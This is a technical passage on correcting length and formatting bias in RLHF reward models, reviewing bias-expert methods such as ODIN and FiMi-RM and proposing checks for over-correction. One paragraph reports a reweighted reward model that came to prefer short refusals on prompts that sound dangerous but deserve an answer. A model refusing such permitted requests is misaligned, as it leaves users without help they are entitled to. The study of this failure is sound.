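The bias expert can still learn aspects of quality that correlate with length. The curve it fitted rises steeply and almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and in some cases falls slightly. A crude preference for longer answers could produce this shape, but so could real differences in quality, if the start of an answer adds more than the rest. Zhao and colleagues say it is an open question whether human preferences are independent of length.

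A second weakness is that the fitting model pools single answers from many prompts. Lamparth and colleagues applied the correction of Huang and colleagues, which also pools prompts, to five reward models and then measured the correlation between score and length within prompts. It was slightly positive for one model (0.05) and negative for the other four, reaching −0.23. The correction had apparently removed too much from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, which are the ones that matter. An expert trained on differences between paired answers avoids this error.

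When the correct answers are known, a designer can also separate bias from quality. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses as its reward a critic, a network trained to predict whether a mathematical solution will turn out correct. This critic has the opposite bias, against long solutions. Its average score falls from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of solutions to 0.13 at the length limit, but accuracy falls about as much, from 0.92 to 0.14, so most of the trend is justified. Among correct solutions, the score falls only from 0.92 to 0.61, and among incorrect ones from 0.37 to 0.17. A length expert fitted to all solutions together would learn the whole drop of 0.75. The researchers instead fit their length correction separately to correct and incorrect solutions, so it captures only the part of the drop that correctness doesn't explain.

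Even after this correction, longer solutions still scored somewhat lower among the correct ones and now scored higher among the incorrect ones. The researchers then used the corrected score directly as the reward in four reinforcement learning runs. They applied none of a similar curve in the first run, a different part of it in each of the next two, and all of it in the fourth. Solution length changed by −35%, −4%, +13% and +34% respectively. With the full correction, accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 21.2% to a peak of 29.2% and then fell to 16.2%. Each setting was run only once, with a critic rather than a preference model, but the results suggest that a modest error in a length curve can strongly affect a policy.

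### The checks

Most of these checks need only held-out preference pairs and the scores of the two experts.

1. Fit a simple curve that predicts people's choices from the difference in length alone, and compare its held-out accuracy with the bias expert's. If the expert is clearly more accurate than the curve, it is using something other than length. An expert that does no better may still be reading content badly, so the next check is needed too.

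2. Test the expert on length-matched pairs, whose two answers are about equally long. An expert on length should agree with people about 50% of the time. With 2,000 such pairs the standard error is 1.1 points, so even 53% would be good evidence that the expert has learned more than length.

3. Edit the answers. Changing the meaning at constant length should leave the expert's score almost unchanged, while padding should move it. Zheng and colleagues report a test of the first kind, but only for one pair of solutions and one pair of sentences, which is too few. For padding they repeated steps word for word or had a language model rewrite them at greater length, and a manual check of 300 expanded sentences found that 95.3% had kept their meaning.

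4. Check calibration on pairs that the expert did not train on. Group them by the probability that the expert gives to the longer answer, and compare it with how often people chose that answer. A fitted temperature above 1 means that the expert is overconfident. The expert does its work on the training pairs, though, and the main expert learns almost nothing from any that the bias expert has memorized. A designer who freezes the expert can avoid this by training it on four fifths of the data, scoring the remaining fifth, and rotating until every pair has a score from an expert that never saw it.

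5. For a jointly trained expert, compare its score gaps with the length curve from the first check. Such an expert has no calibration target of its own, because the human choices fix only the sum of the two scores, but gaps that are consistently larger than the curve's mean that it subtracts too much. Rescaling it afterward doesn't help, since the main expert has already adapted to it. The designer has to freeze the rescaled expert and train the main expert again.

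6. Collect the held-out pairs on which the main expert alone and the sum of both experts prefer different answers. These are the reversals of the second theorem, with the sum standing in for the full evidence. People should then read a sample of them closely, judging content and ignoring length as far as they can. If they mostly side with the sum, the bias expert has removed something that the main expert needed.

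## Reading a fall in preference accuracy

After training, the main expert's preference accuracy on held-out pairs is usually a little lower than an ordinary reward model's. Some loss is normal because held-out pairs tend to come from the same annotators as the training pairs and contain the same bias, so a model that ignores length will disagree with the annotators wherever length decided their choice. But a main expert that has failed to learn what makes an answer good also loses accuracy, so overall accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

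### What a correct reward model would score

The invented example, in which people's choices follow q + 0.3l, shows roughly how large the normal loss is. If the noise in quality has an SD of 1, people choose the longer answer in 62% of pairs. The table splits the pairs into chosen-longer pairs, where people chose the longer answer, and rejected-longer pairs, where they rejected it. Balanced accuracy is the unweighted average of the accuracies on the two groups.

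| Reward model | All pairs (%) | Chosen-longer (%) | Rejected-longer (%) | Balanced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, q + 0.3l | 71.0 | 84.0 | 49.4 | 66.7 |
| Correct, q | 70.5 | 78.2 | 57.6 | 67.9 |
| Over-corrected, q − 0.5l | 65.8 | 62.7 | 71.1 | 66.9 |

The ordinary model has the highest possible accuracy over all pairs, because it has learned exactly what drives the choices and the rest is chance. The correct model, which scores quality alone, is half a point less accurate overall. It is 5.8 points less accurate on pairs where the chosen response is longer and 8.2 points more accurate on pairs where the rejected response is longer, but the first kind is more common. Balanced accuracy weights the two kinds equally, and by that measure the correct model is 1.2 points ahead.

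The over-corrected model also has slightly higher balanced accuracy than the ordinary one. A rise in balanced accuracy is therefore a sign that the model relies less on the shortcut, but not that the correction was the right size. Over-correction is easier to see in the other columns, where overall accuracy is down by 5.2 points and the model now does better on rejected-longer pairs than on chosen-longer ones. Equal accuracy on the two subsets would also be the wrong target. The correct model's accuracies are about 21 points apart because, when longer answers tend to be better, pairs in which the longer answer won are usually easier to judge.

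### ODIN's lost point

The test data for *ODIN* come from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The ordinary reward model agreed with people on 86.8% of chosen-longer pairs but only 39.3% of rejected-longer pairs, so when the shorter answer was the better one it did worse than a coin flip. The quality head scored 82.4% and 45.4%. Since 66% of the pairs are chosen-longer, the overall accuracies should be about

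ordinary: 0.66 × 86.8 + 0.34 × 39.3 = 70.65

quality head: 0.66 × 82.4 + 0.34 × 45.4 = 69.82

This is a fall of 0.8 points, close to the published fall from 70.1% to 69.2%. Balanced accuracy rises from 63.05% to 63.90%. The quality head loses 4.4 points on one subset and gains 6.1 on the other, and overall accuracy falls only because the first subset is nearly twice as large.

The researchers call the drop insignificant, given how much correlation with length they removed and how often the longer answer wins in these data. The subset accuracies support this. A variant without the orthogonality penalty scored 83.3% and 44.8% on the two subsets, which kept overall accuracy at 70.1% and gave a balanced accuracy of 64.05%. Most of the shift between the subsets therefore happened without lowering overall accuracy. Adding the penalty continued the shift slightly without improving the average of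 the two accuracies. The researchers kept it because it further reduced the correlation with length and led to better policies, neither of which accuracy measures.

### FiMi-RM's discarded shortcut

Zhao and colleagues report the same split for FiMi-RM, their reward model with a penalty on a fitted length curve. They trained reward models from the base models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on HH data and re-implemented ODIN. The balanced figures in the table are calculated from their subset accuracies.

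| Base model | Reward model | All pairs (%) | Chosen-longer (%) | Rejected-longer (%) | Balanced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Ordinary | 70.14 | 80.72 | 56.88 | 68.80 |
| Qwen | ODIN | 70.08 | 78.61 | 59.50 | 69.06 |
| Qwen | FiMi-RM | 69.75 | 73.60 | 65.70 | 69.65 |
| Gemma | Ordinary | 66.42 | 80.86 | 47.63 | 64.25 |
| Gemma | ODIN | 67.81 | 76.81 | 56.69 | 66.75 |
| Gemma | FiMi-RM | 67.34 | 69.07 | 66.38 | 67.73 |

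On Qwen, FiMi-RM lost 7.1 points on chosen-longer pairs and gained 8.8 on rejected-longer pairs. Because 58% of the pairs are chosen-longer, overall accuracy fell by 0.39 points, while balanced accuracy rose by 0.85. The test set has about 5,000 pairs, so each overall accuracy has a standard error of roughly 0.65 points. The overall fall and the balanced rise may both be due to chance, but the shifts within the subsets are too large to be. On Gemma, where the ordinary model relied more heavily on length, overall accuracy rose by 0.9 points and balanced accuracy by 3.5.

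Zhao and colleagues argue that accuracy drops on chosen-longer pairs because the reward model has stopped using length as a shortcut, not because it has become worse at judging quality. Always picking the longer answer would score 100% on that subset without understanding the text. Since that subset is the larger one, a biased model can raise its overall accuracy just by doing well there. They add that a reward model that had become worse at judging quality should produce worse policies, and theirs produced better ones.

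They tested this in two ways, with best-of-N sampling and with direct preference optimization (DPO). In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers, here eight, and the reward model picks one. DPO trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage, and here each reward model relabeled 8,000 pairs for the training. GPT-4 then compared the resulting answers with those from the starting model. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for GPT-4's bias toward long answers.

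| Test | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Plain win rate (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8, Qwen | 68.25 → 72.59 | 73.84 → 76.39 | 148 → 125 |
| Best of 8, Gemma | 62.91 → 66.68 | 65.77 → 67.77 | 179 → 123 |
| DPO, Qwen | 58.56 → 62.17 | 61.73 → 67.32 | 254 → 174 |
| DPO, Gemma | 57.35 → 59.47 | 59.81 → 61.61 | 267 → 189 |

The arrows go from the ordinary reward model's results to FiMi-RM's. The plain win rate is the more persuasive column because it rose even though the answers got shorter and the judge tends to prefer long ones. FiMi-RM also beat the re-implemented ODIN on both win rates in all four tests. After DPO, the average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, rose from 4.44 to 4.82 with Qwen and from 3.53 to 3.99 with Gemma. Accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose by 1.6 points with each model.

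Overall preference accuracy would have been a poor guide to these results. On Qwen, an ordinary reward model with a simple length penalty had the highest accuracy (70.45%), but it led to the DPO policy with the lowest length-controlled win rate. FiMi-RM ranks first on both base models in balanced accuracy and in the win rates.

The downstream results make a serious loss of ability unlikely, but they don't show that the correction is the right size. Zhao and colleagues didn't run PPO because they thought it took too many resources and was too sensitive to settings. Best-of-8 sampling only chooses among answers the language model already produces, so it exploits the reward model's errors less than reinforcement learning does. Zhao and colleagues also treat similar accuracy on the two subsets as a sign of success. On Gemma the two accuracies are within 3 points of each other, which is too close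 if length and quality are correlated as they are in the invented example.

They acknowledge in their limitations section that people often prefer more detailed answers, for instance in summaries or open-ended questions, that such answers are naturally longer, and that users sometimes ask for length explicitly. Some of the 7.1 points on pairs where the chosen answer is longer could therefore be over-correction, which Bu and colleagues had already found in other methods.

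### Real losses in text classification

The method came from work on classifiers, where the loss of accuracy was larger. In the 2019 experiments of He and colleagues, the loss was greater when the bias expert was more accurate. A BERT classifier trained in the ordinary way scored 90.8% on SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs. BERT scored 89.8% when trained with an expert given only the second sentence (61.8% accurate), 86.5% with one that used handmade features (76.7% accurate), and 84.7% with one given all the words of both sentences but not their order (81.2% accurate).

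Accuracy fell far more for weaker main models. Decomposable Attention, an older model that compares words without regard to order, dropped from 85.3% to 62.6% with the last of these experts. That expert had already captured nearly everything the main model could learn, including much about meaning.

They give two reasons for the losses. First, their method prepares the classifier for data in which the shortcut no longer works, so it doesn't maximize accuracy on data in which the shortcut does work, and some loss there is normal. Second, the classifier gets a weak gradient from examples that the bias expert already solves. In their derivation, the bias expert adds a term that opposes the ordinary gradient, and the two cancel as the expert's probability for the correct label approaches 1.

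An experiment with an artificial shortcut isolates this effect. He et al. put a label word in front of the second sentence of each example. The word was the correct label in a chosen share of the training examples, and random in the rest and in the whole test set. Relying on the word can't help on this test set, so any loss of accuracy there is real. In the ideal case, the bias expert uses only this word, and training then amounts to deleting the examples whose labels the word reveals. Accuracy still fell when the share was high, because too few useful examples remained. If the word revealed every label, the main model would get no gradient and could only guess.

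Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, measured the damage on more tasks, averaging over five runs. It was worst on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where a classifier decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Duplicates usually share many words, so the bias expert used word overlap. In the PAWS challenge set, nearly all pairs share most of their words, but most are not duplicates.

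| Test set and class | Ordinary BERT (%) | Product of experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| QQP, duplicates | 88.4 | 80.8 |
| QQP, non-duplicates | 92.5 | 93.5 |
| PAWS, duplicates | 96.9 | 71.0 |
| PAWS, non-duplicates | 9.8 | 49.9 |

Much of the 26-point fall in accuracy on PAWS duplicates, which looks like the worst result, comes from losing a shortcut. Ordinary BERT called almost every PAWS pair a duplicate, including 90.2% of the non-duplicates, so its 96.9% accuracy on duplicates reflects very little skill. Debiasing raised the average accuracy over the two classes from 53.4% to 60.5%. Still, the debiased classifier had learned little to replace the shortcut, since it missed 29% of the duplicates and did no better than chance on the non-duplicates.

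The QQP result is more worrying. The classifier lost 7.6 points on duplicates and gained only 1.0 on non-duplicates, so its average over the two classes fell by 3.3 points. Some of this is normal, because QQP has the same overlap bias in its training and test data, and its two classes don't correspond neatly to pairs where the shortcut works and pairs where it fails. But Utama and colleagues also found that QQP was unusually likely to leave the main model with too little training signal. A model using only overlap features could classify almost 80% of the training examples correctly, and the bias expert gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of them. On MNLI, only 12% of examples passed that threshold, and the product of experts lost only 1.6 points. With confidence regularization, their own alternative, the loss on QQP duplicates was less than half as large.

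*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, April 2026) reports that SNLI accuracy fell only from 89.30% to 89.10%, about 20 test examples, while agreement with a bias model that saw only the second sentence fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. Despite the title, the method is not a product of experts, so the result does not show how much accuracy a product of experts would lose. The method gives each training example a weight that shrinks as the bias model's confidence grows. By the printed formula, the largest weight is only about five times the smallest, so every example keeps a substantial weight, which may be why so little accuracy was lost.

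The study also labels its test of different debiasing strengths as simulated, and it gives the bias model's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another. The higher figure can't be right for the same test set, because two models that are correct on 57.7% and 89.1% of the examples must agree on at least 46.8% of them. The study is weak evidence that debiasing reduces preference accuracy only slightly, and it has little bearing on a real product of experts.

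Reward models with a true length expert should be closer to MNLI than to QQP, because length predicts preferences only weakly. Suppose the length expert gives the longer answer a 66% chance of winning and the main expert still scores both answers equally. When the longer answer is the chosen one, the gradient factor is then 0.34, compared with 0.5 in ordinary training, so about two thirds of the gradient remains. If the bias expert were 90% sure, only a fifth would remain. A bias expert that reads the text can easily become that confident, leaving the main expert little gradient on the pairs where the difference in quality is clearest.

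Yet Shen and colleagues' main expert, which was trained with a bias expert that does read the text, lost no accuracy. This is probably because it kept much of its reliance on length. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for the reward model built on BLOOMZ, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for the one built on LLaMA. Unchanged accuracy is a good sign only if reliance on length has fallen.

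### Telling the two losses apart

Length-matched pairs, which also help check the bias expert, are the cleanest test of whether the main expert has lost ability, because discarding the length shortcut should not lower accuracy on them. In the invented example, all three reward models have the same accuracy on these pairs. A fall in accuracy on them means the main expert has become worse at judging content. For the same reason, length-matched pairs cannot detect over-correction.

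RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, includes this comparison. For each prompt, a language model rewrites a correct and an incorrect answer in plainer styles, so that each has a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy split, the incorrect answer does in the Hard split, and the styles match in the Normal split. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) used RM-Bench to compare ways of reweighting training pairs to counter length and formatting bias.

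In one comparison run, Wang and colleagues weighted pairs by length alone. Accuracy on Hard rose from 42.0% to 72.0%, but accuracy on Easy fell from 87.6% to 46.3%, so the average of the two dropped by 5.7 points. Accuracy also fell by 3.3 points on Normal and by 9.4 points on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2. The run is a good example of failure because the model both over-corrected and lost ability. However, it was a single run with a crude rule that they hadn't tuned, so it is weak evidence about length corrections in general.

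Their main method kept overall RM-Bench accuracy almost steady, at 66.4% compared with 66.9%. However, on prompts that sound dangerous but deserve an answer, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on Easy and from 92.2% to 75.4% on Normal. The correct answer to these prompts is typically long, and the incorrect one is a short refusal. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to 2,112 of the 74,508 training pairs, in which people had rejected a short refusal. When they restored the normal weight of these pairs, the loss on Normal shrank from 16.8 to 4.5 points. A developer should therefore break accuracy down by type of prompt as well as by length.

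Another useful check is to add the bias expert's score back to the main expert's. When Utama and colleagues did this with a classifier trained on MNLI, accuracy on ordinary test data returned to that of plain BERT, and the old failures on the challenge set returned too. If the sum is as accurate as an ordinary reward model, the information missing from the main expert is in the bias expert. If the bias expert sees only length, that information can only be about length. If the sum is still less accurate than an ordinary reward model, the problem is in the training itself.

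A fall in overall accuracy is acceptable if accuracy drops on chosen-longer pairs and rises on rejected-longer pairs, while neither balanced accuracy nor accuracy on length-matched pairs falls. If accuracy falls on length-matched pairs, or on both chosen-longer and rejected-longer pairs, the main expert has lost ability and shouldn't be used for reinforcement learning. If accuracy has only shifted between chosen-longer and rejected-longer pairs, but so far that it is now higher on rejected-longer pairs, over-correction is the more likely fault.

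The weak point of the rule is balanced accuracy, which weights the two subsets equally and so assumes that the longer answer would win half the time without the bias. A developer can avoid this assumption by calculating how often the longer answer would have to win for the gains and losses to cancel. For ODIN, this break-even share is 6.1 / (4.4 + 6.1), or 58%. For FiMi-RM, it is 55% on Qwen and 61% on Gemma. If the longer answer would win more often than that without the bias, the ordinary reward model was more accurate.

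Nobody knows the deserved share for OpenAssistant or HH, but the invented example shows that it can determine whether a model passes the test. In that example, people with no length bias would still choose the longer answer in 58% of pairs. The over-corrected model breaks even at 50%, so it just passes a test with equal weights but would clearly fail one with the right weights.

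## Testing whether needed length and structure are punished

How often the longer answer should win depends on what people asked for, so accuracy figures alone can't show whether a main expert punishes length that an answer needs. The most direct evidence comes from Bu and colleagues, who trained four reward models on WebGPT (about 19,600 pairs), starting from the language model Vicuna-7B. The first was an ordinary reward model, and the second was their own version of ODIN with the length head dropped. The third was an ordinary reward model trained on a balanced selection of pairs, in which the longer answer wins as often as it loses at each difference in length. The fourth used their own method, which keeps the length head and weights it according to the prompt.

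The table compares the first three models. The failure rate is the share of pairs in which a reward model gives the higher score to the answer that people rejected. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Reward model | Accuracy, all pairs (%) | Failure rate, rejected-longer (%) | Failure rate, chosen-longer (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Prefers the longer answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
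| Ordinary | 62.2 | 64.2 | 19.5 | 58.2 | 74 |
| Balanced data | 59.1 | 37.2 | 44.3 | 59.2 | 48 |
| ODIN | 57.9 | 39.1 | 45.1 | 57.9 | 48 |

ODIN gained 25.1 points of accuracy on pairs where the rejected answer was longer and lost 25.6 points on pairs where the chosen answer was longer. Balanced accuracy did not rise here, though it rose by almost a point in ODIN's own test data, and overall accuracy fell by 4.3 points. At these rates, ODIN is the more accurate model only if the longer answer is the better one in fewer than 49.5% of pairs.

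The ordinary model's figures imply that people chose the longer answer in about 59% of pairs. The ordinary model chose it in 74%, which is clearly too many, and ODIN in 48%. If people's bias favors long answers, the right share is somewhere below 59%, but it would have to be below 50% for ODIN not to have over-corrected at all. (With a share of 59%, the overall accuracies of ODIN and the balanced-data model should be about half a point lower than published, so differences of that size mean little here.)

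Bu and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other base models and on two other datasets. The arrows go from the ordinary reward model to ODIN.

| Test | Accuracy (%) | Rank correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B as base model | 64.5 → 60.2 | 0.44 → −0.13 |
| Vicuna-13B as base model | 63.3 → 58.7 | 0.27 → 0.23 |
| Stack (technical questions) | 60.7 → 54.4 | 0.36 → 0.10 |
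| RM-static (multi-turn dialogues) | 63.4 → 63.1 | 0.66 → 0.23 |

The loss of accuracy evidently depends on the data. On RM-static, ODIN lost most of its correlation with length and almost no accuracy. With Vicuna-13B, its accuracy fell 4.6 points although the correlation hardly changed, so over-correction is an unlikely explanation. That model probably became worse at judging content, which may also explain part of the loss with Vicuna-7B. Accuracy on length-matched pairs would show whether this is right, but the paper doesn't report it.

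### What happened to the policies

Bu and colleagues then trained a policy with each reward model. Answers averaged 198 tokens before reinforcement learning, 261 with the ordinary reward model, 206 with ODIN and 125 with the balanced-data model. GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with those of the policy trained with the ordinary reward model, and judged some of the comparisons to be ties.

| Policy | "Length-sensitive" prompts: wins / losses (%) | "Length-neutral" prompts: wins / losses (%) |
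|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12 / 52 | 20 / 48 |
| Balanced data | 20 / 56 | 30 / 34 |
| ODIN | 26 / 40 | 30 / 22 |

ODIN's policy lost more often than it won on the prompts that supposedly call for length, and won more often on the others, which is what over-correction would produce. But every published rate is a multiple of two percentage points, which suggests only 50 prompts of each kind. ODIN's 26% and 40% would then be 13 wins and 20 losses, a difference that could easily be chance. The balanced-data policy's 10 wins and 28 losses are much harder to attribute to chance. GPT-4o may also have favored the ordinary policy for its longer answers.

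In one comparison, ODIN's answers were about as long as the starting policy's but did much better against the same opponent. Reinforcement learning with the quality head therefore seems to have improved the answers without lengthening them.

On the test pairs, the balanced-data model and ODIN both scored the longer answer higher 48% of the time, and both sets of scores had a slightly negative correlation with length. Yet the policy trained with one shortened its answers by more than a third, while the policy trained with the other barely changed their length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a better test set can't rule out such unexpected results. They construct four starting policies and one corrected reward model whose scores on a fixed test set are the same in all four cases. Training succeeds with the first policy, succeeds but adds a new bias with the second, replaces the old bias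 with a new one in the third case, and over-corrects in the fourth. Even a tester who knew the true reward of every test answer couldn't use the test set to tell these cases apart.

A long-winded starting policy can shorten its answers by dropping padding, but one that is already terse has to cut content. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend testing a corrected reward model on at least two starting policies of different origin, either by using it to pick the best of several answers or in a short reinforcement learning run.

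### Sorting prompts by which answer won

The main weakness of Bu and colleagues' test is how they sorted the data. They called a pair "length-sensitive" if the longer answer had won and "length-neutral" if the shorter one had. These labels mean the same as chosen-longer and rejected-longer, so they describe the outcome of one comparison, not what the prompt needed. A prompt with three answers could be length-sensitive in one pair and length-neutral in another.

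If people chose at random between equally good answers, half of the pairs would count as length-sensitive even on prompts where length made no difference. Some of ODIN's rise in failures from 19.5% to 45.1% therefore comes only from losing the length shortcut. The policy figures have the same problem if Bu and colleagues sorted those prompts by the same rule, as they appear to have done.

Benchmarks that contain only pairs won by the shorter answer can't show whether a reward model punishes needed length or structure. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses 1,000 pairs in which humans preferred the shorter answer, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always preferred the shorter answer would score 100%.

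*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) uses a similar measure, based on pairs in which people preferred a much shorter answer. ODIN, rebuilt on the 3-billion-parameter model OpenLLaMA, scored 46.3% on it, compared with 24.9% for an ordinary reward model. But the policy trained with ODIN won 12.2% of length-controlled comparisons with a fixed opponent, down from 17.0% for the policy it started from. Its average answer length had halved, from 2,061 to 1,026. Another policy in the study, whose reward model was trained on edited answers, averaged 1,072 and won 36.1%, so short answers alone don't explain ODIN's low win rate.

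It would be better to divide prompts by what is known about them before anyone compares the answers. People could read each prompt and note whether it calls for a fact, an explanation or a full procedure. Bu and colleagues come closer to this in another experiment, where they group Reddit questions by forum, such as baking or legal advice, and measure how strongly people's ratings correlate with answer length in each.

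### Editing the answers

Bu and colleagues' forum experiment uses a measure that they call the Length Effect. They lengthen the chosen answer of each pair and shorten the rejected one, and record the reward model's accuracy. Then they do the opposite, shortening the chosen answer and lengthening the rejected one:

Length Effect = |accuracy(chosen lengthened, rejected shortened) − accuracy(chosen shortened, rejected lengthened)|

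If an ordinary reward model agrees with people on 80 of 100 pairs after the first edit and on 45 after the second, its Length Effect is 0.35. A model that agrees on 62 both times has a Length Effect of zero. An over-corrected model that agrees on 45 after the first edit and on 80 after the second would also have a Length Effect of 0.35, because the absolute value removes the sign. ODIN had a smaller Length Effect than the ordinary model on the four forums, but we can't tell from this whether ODIN still favored length a little or had begun to punish it.

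Leaving out the absolute value fixes this, since a negative result then means the reward model favors short answers. Accuracy also changes only when a ranking flips, whereas a policy responds to every change in score, so a tester should record the average change in score as well. The paper doesn't describe how the edits were made either, and a shortened answer may deserve a lower score if the cut removed something useful.

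#### Padding

The simplest edit adds words without adding content. Fein and colleagues tested this edit with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each problem they collected a correct solution, an incorrect one and a padded version of the correct one, averaging 171, 184 and 477 words respectively. A fair reward model should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often with and without the padding. An older model based on DeBERTa performed at chance on the unpadded solutions but usually chose the correct one when it was padded. Several newer models became less accurate when the correct solution was padded.

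These newer models had no bias expert, but the test would also work for a main expert. Its padding is rather extreme, at nearly three times the original length, and most readers would also mark such an answer down. Padding of 20% or 50% would be closer to what a policy might add. A padded answer can reasonably score slightly lower, but the penalty is too large if it puts a correct answer below a wrong one.

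Kim and colleagues count how often a reward model's ranking reverses after edits meant to change length but not meaning. They had GPT-4o-mini add or delete filler, repeat or prune sentences, and paraphrase. A second model then checked that the meaning hadn't changed. The flip ratio of a pair is the share of these edited comparisons in which the reward model changes its preference. Pairs with a ratio above 0.5 count as biased, and 47.4% of about 50,000 pairs met that threshold.

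The test was used only to find a bias toward long answers, but it also works in reverse. A tester would take pairs in which the main expert scores the shorter answer higher, trim the padding from the longer one until the lengths match, and score the pair again. If the trimmed answer now scores higher, the other answer had scored higher before because it was shorter.

#### Removing what an answer needs

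To find out whether a reward model punishes useful words, a tester has to remove useful content from a response, such as a step of a proof, a warning from medical instructions or one of five items the prompt asked for. The score should then fall. Padding tests don't check this because they only show how the model scores useless words.

In the invented example, the over-corrected main expert scores q − 0.5l. If deleting a step lowers quality by 0.3 and shortens the answer by 1 SD, the score changes by −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2, so the damaged answer scores higher than the complete one. Replacing the step with filler of the same length would correctly lower the score by 0.3. Comparing the two edits shows whether the expert fails to detect the missing step or detects it but gives more weight to brevity. Kim and colleagues make edits of the second kind, removing detail at constant length, but use them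 for training rather than testing. Nobody appears to have published the deletion test for a reward model trained with a bias expert.

#### Prompts that state a length

A tester can write two answers, one of about 300 words and one of about 100, and score both under two versions of a prompt, one asking for 300 words and the other for 100. Only the prompt changes, so a fair reward model should reverse its preference, scoring the answer of the requested length higher each time.

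Suppose the long answer scores 0.2 below the short one when the prompt asks for 300 words and 1.4 below it when the prompt asks for 100. The reward model scores the short answer higher both times, but the instruction still changes the gap by 1.2. If the two answers fit their own prompts equally well, the average gap of −0.8 is a fixed penalty on the longer answer, and it is large enough to outweigh the request for 300 words.

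For trained policies, the nearest published evidence comes from IFEval, whose instructions include minimum word counts and numbers of bullet points. In the Llama 3 experiments of Li and colleagues, two policies trained with Shen and colleagues' method scored 71.7% and 49.7%, compared with 70.1% and 45.1% for policies trained with an ordinary reward model. These scores show no sign of harm, although an overall score could hide a loss on the length instructions. A plain length penalty lowered the first policy's score to 65.5%.

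#### Correcting for the editor

A language model that rewrites an answer tends to change more than its length. It may also fix typos, smooth the tone or tidy the formatting, and the reward model responds to all of these. Reber and colleagues correct for this by rewriting twice and leaving the original out of the comparison. With RATE, a long answer is first shortened and the result is then lengthened again:

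effect of length = r(lengthened again) − r(shortened)

For a short answer, the editor reverses the order, lengthening the text first and then shortening it again, and the effect is r(lengthened) − r(shortened again). Both texts in each comparison have been through the editor, so any other changes it tends to make should cancel out.

In a test with a known answer, Reber and colleagues showed why a rewrite should be compared with a second rewrite rather than with the original. They added typos to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to change how each review began and nothing else, and it fixed the typos anyway. One review scored −7.6 with its typos, −5.6 after the first rewrite and −5.6 after a second rewrite that restored the vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while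 comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer, zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice costs roughly $60.

RATE's correction assumes that the editor's side effects are the same in both directions and that they affect the score additively. Needed length can break the first assumption. If shortening a proof drops a step, lengthening it again may add filler instead of restoring the step. RATE then measures the effect of padding an incomplete proof, so it can't replace the deletion test. It is best suited to measuring how extra words change the score when the content stays the same, separately for prompts that need detail and prompts that don't.

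### Lists, headings, code and worked steps

Structure poses the same problem as length. A numbered list helps someone follow a recipe but adds nothing to a one-word answer. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzes votes on Compar:IA, a French site where people compare the answers of two language models. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 19.0% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in lists with 6.6% higher odds, after adjusting for the other formatting features and for which models wrote the answers. Code blocks had no detectable effect. But these results are averages over all prompts, and code blocks may be essential to the few answers that need them. The votes also can't show how much of the preference for bold text and lists is bias.

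Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, applied the two-head design to formatting, replacing length with the number of bold words or list items. They scored answers with one head alone. They write that they kept the formatting head, but the results fit the other head, so this is probably a slip. To test the model, they took 200 answers with each feature, removed the feature and compared the two versions. The ordinary reward model scored the bold version higher 89.0% of the time and the list version higher 92.5% of the time. For the model trained against both features, these rates were 50.5% and 53.0%.

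Accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same or improved, with reasoning rising from 85.1% to 89.7%. But Zhang and colleagues removed the pairs in which only one answer had bold text or lists before testing. This was sensible for measuring judgment of content, but it left out the pairs that could show whether the model now punishes useful structure. No published study appears to have tested for this after dropping a formatting expert.

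The 50% preference rate treated as ideal is right only if formatting makes no difference to readers. For a twelve-step installation guide, a fair reward model should prefer the list well over half the time. A pooled rate of 50% could also result from favoring lists too much in casual answers and penalizing them in instructions.

Correcting for a rare feature can also make the reward model less accurate. Fewer than 2% of the answers contained bold text, so many training batches had none and the correlation penalty became unstable. With the plain method, accuracy on the chat part of RewardBench fell from 98.3% to 84.2%. It recovered to 98.0% when the researchers grouped pairs by whether they contained bold text and skipped the penalty for batches without it. Correcting for tables or code blocks would probably cause the same problem.

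A test for needed structure would use the same kind of edit, but on prompts sorted by how much they need structure. The tester turns a list into running text, removes headings or strips the line breaks from code, without changing the words. People must then judge the same pairs, because only their judgments can show how much the structure was worth. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) does this for several features, with human judgments on 100 edited pairs for each. Its skew rate is how often the reward model prefers the version with more of the feature, and its miscalibration rate is how often the model disagrees with the human majority. The miscalibration rate alone wouldn't show the direction of the error, but a skew rate below the rate at which people prefer the same version would indicate over-correction. For example, if people prefer the list in 80% of installation guides and the main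 expert prefers it in 45%, the main expert punishes structure that readers want.

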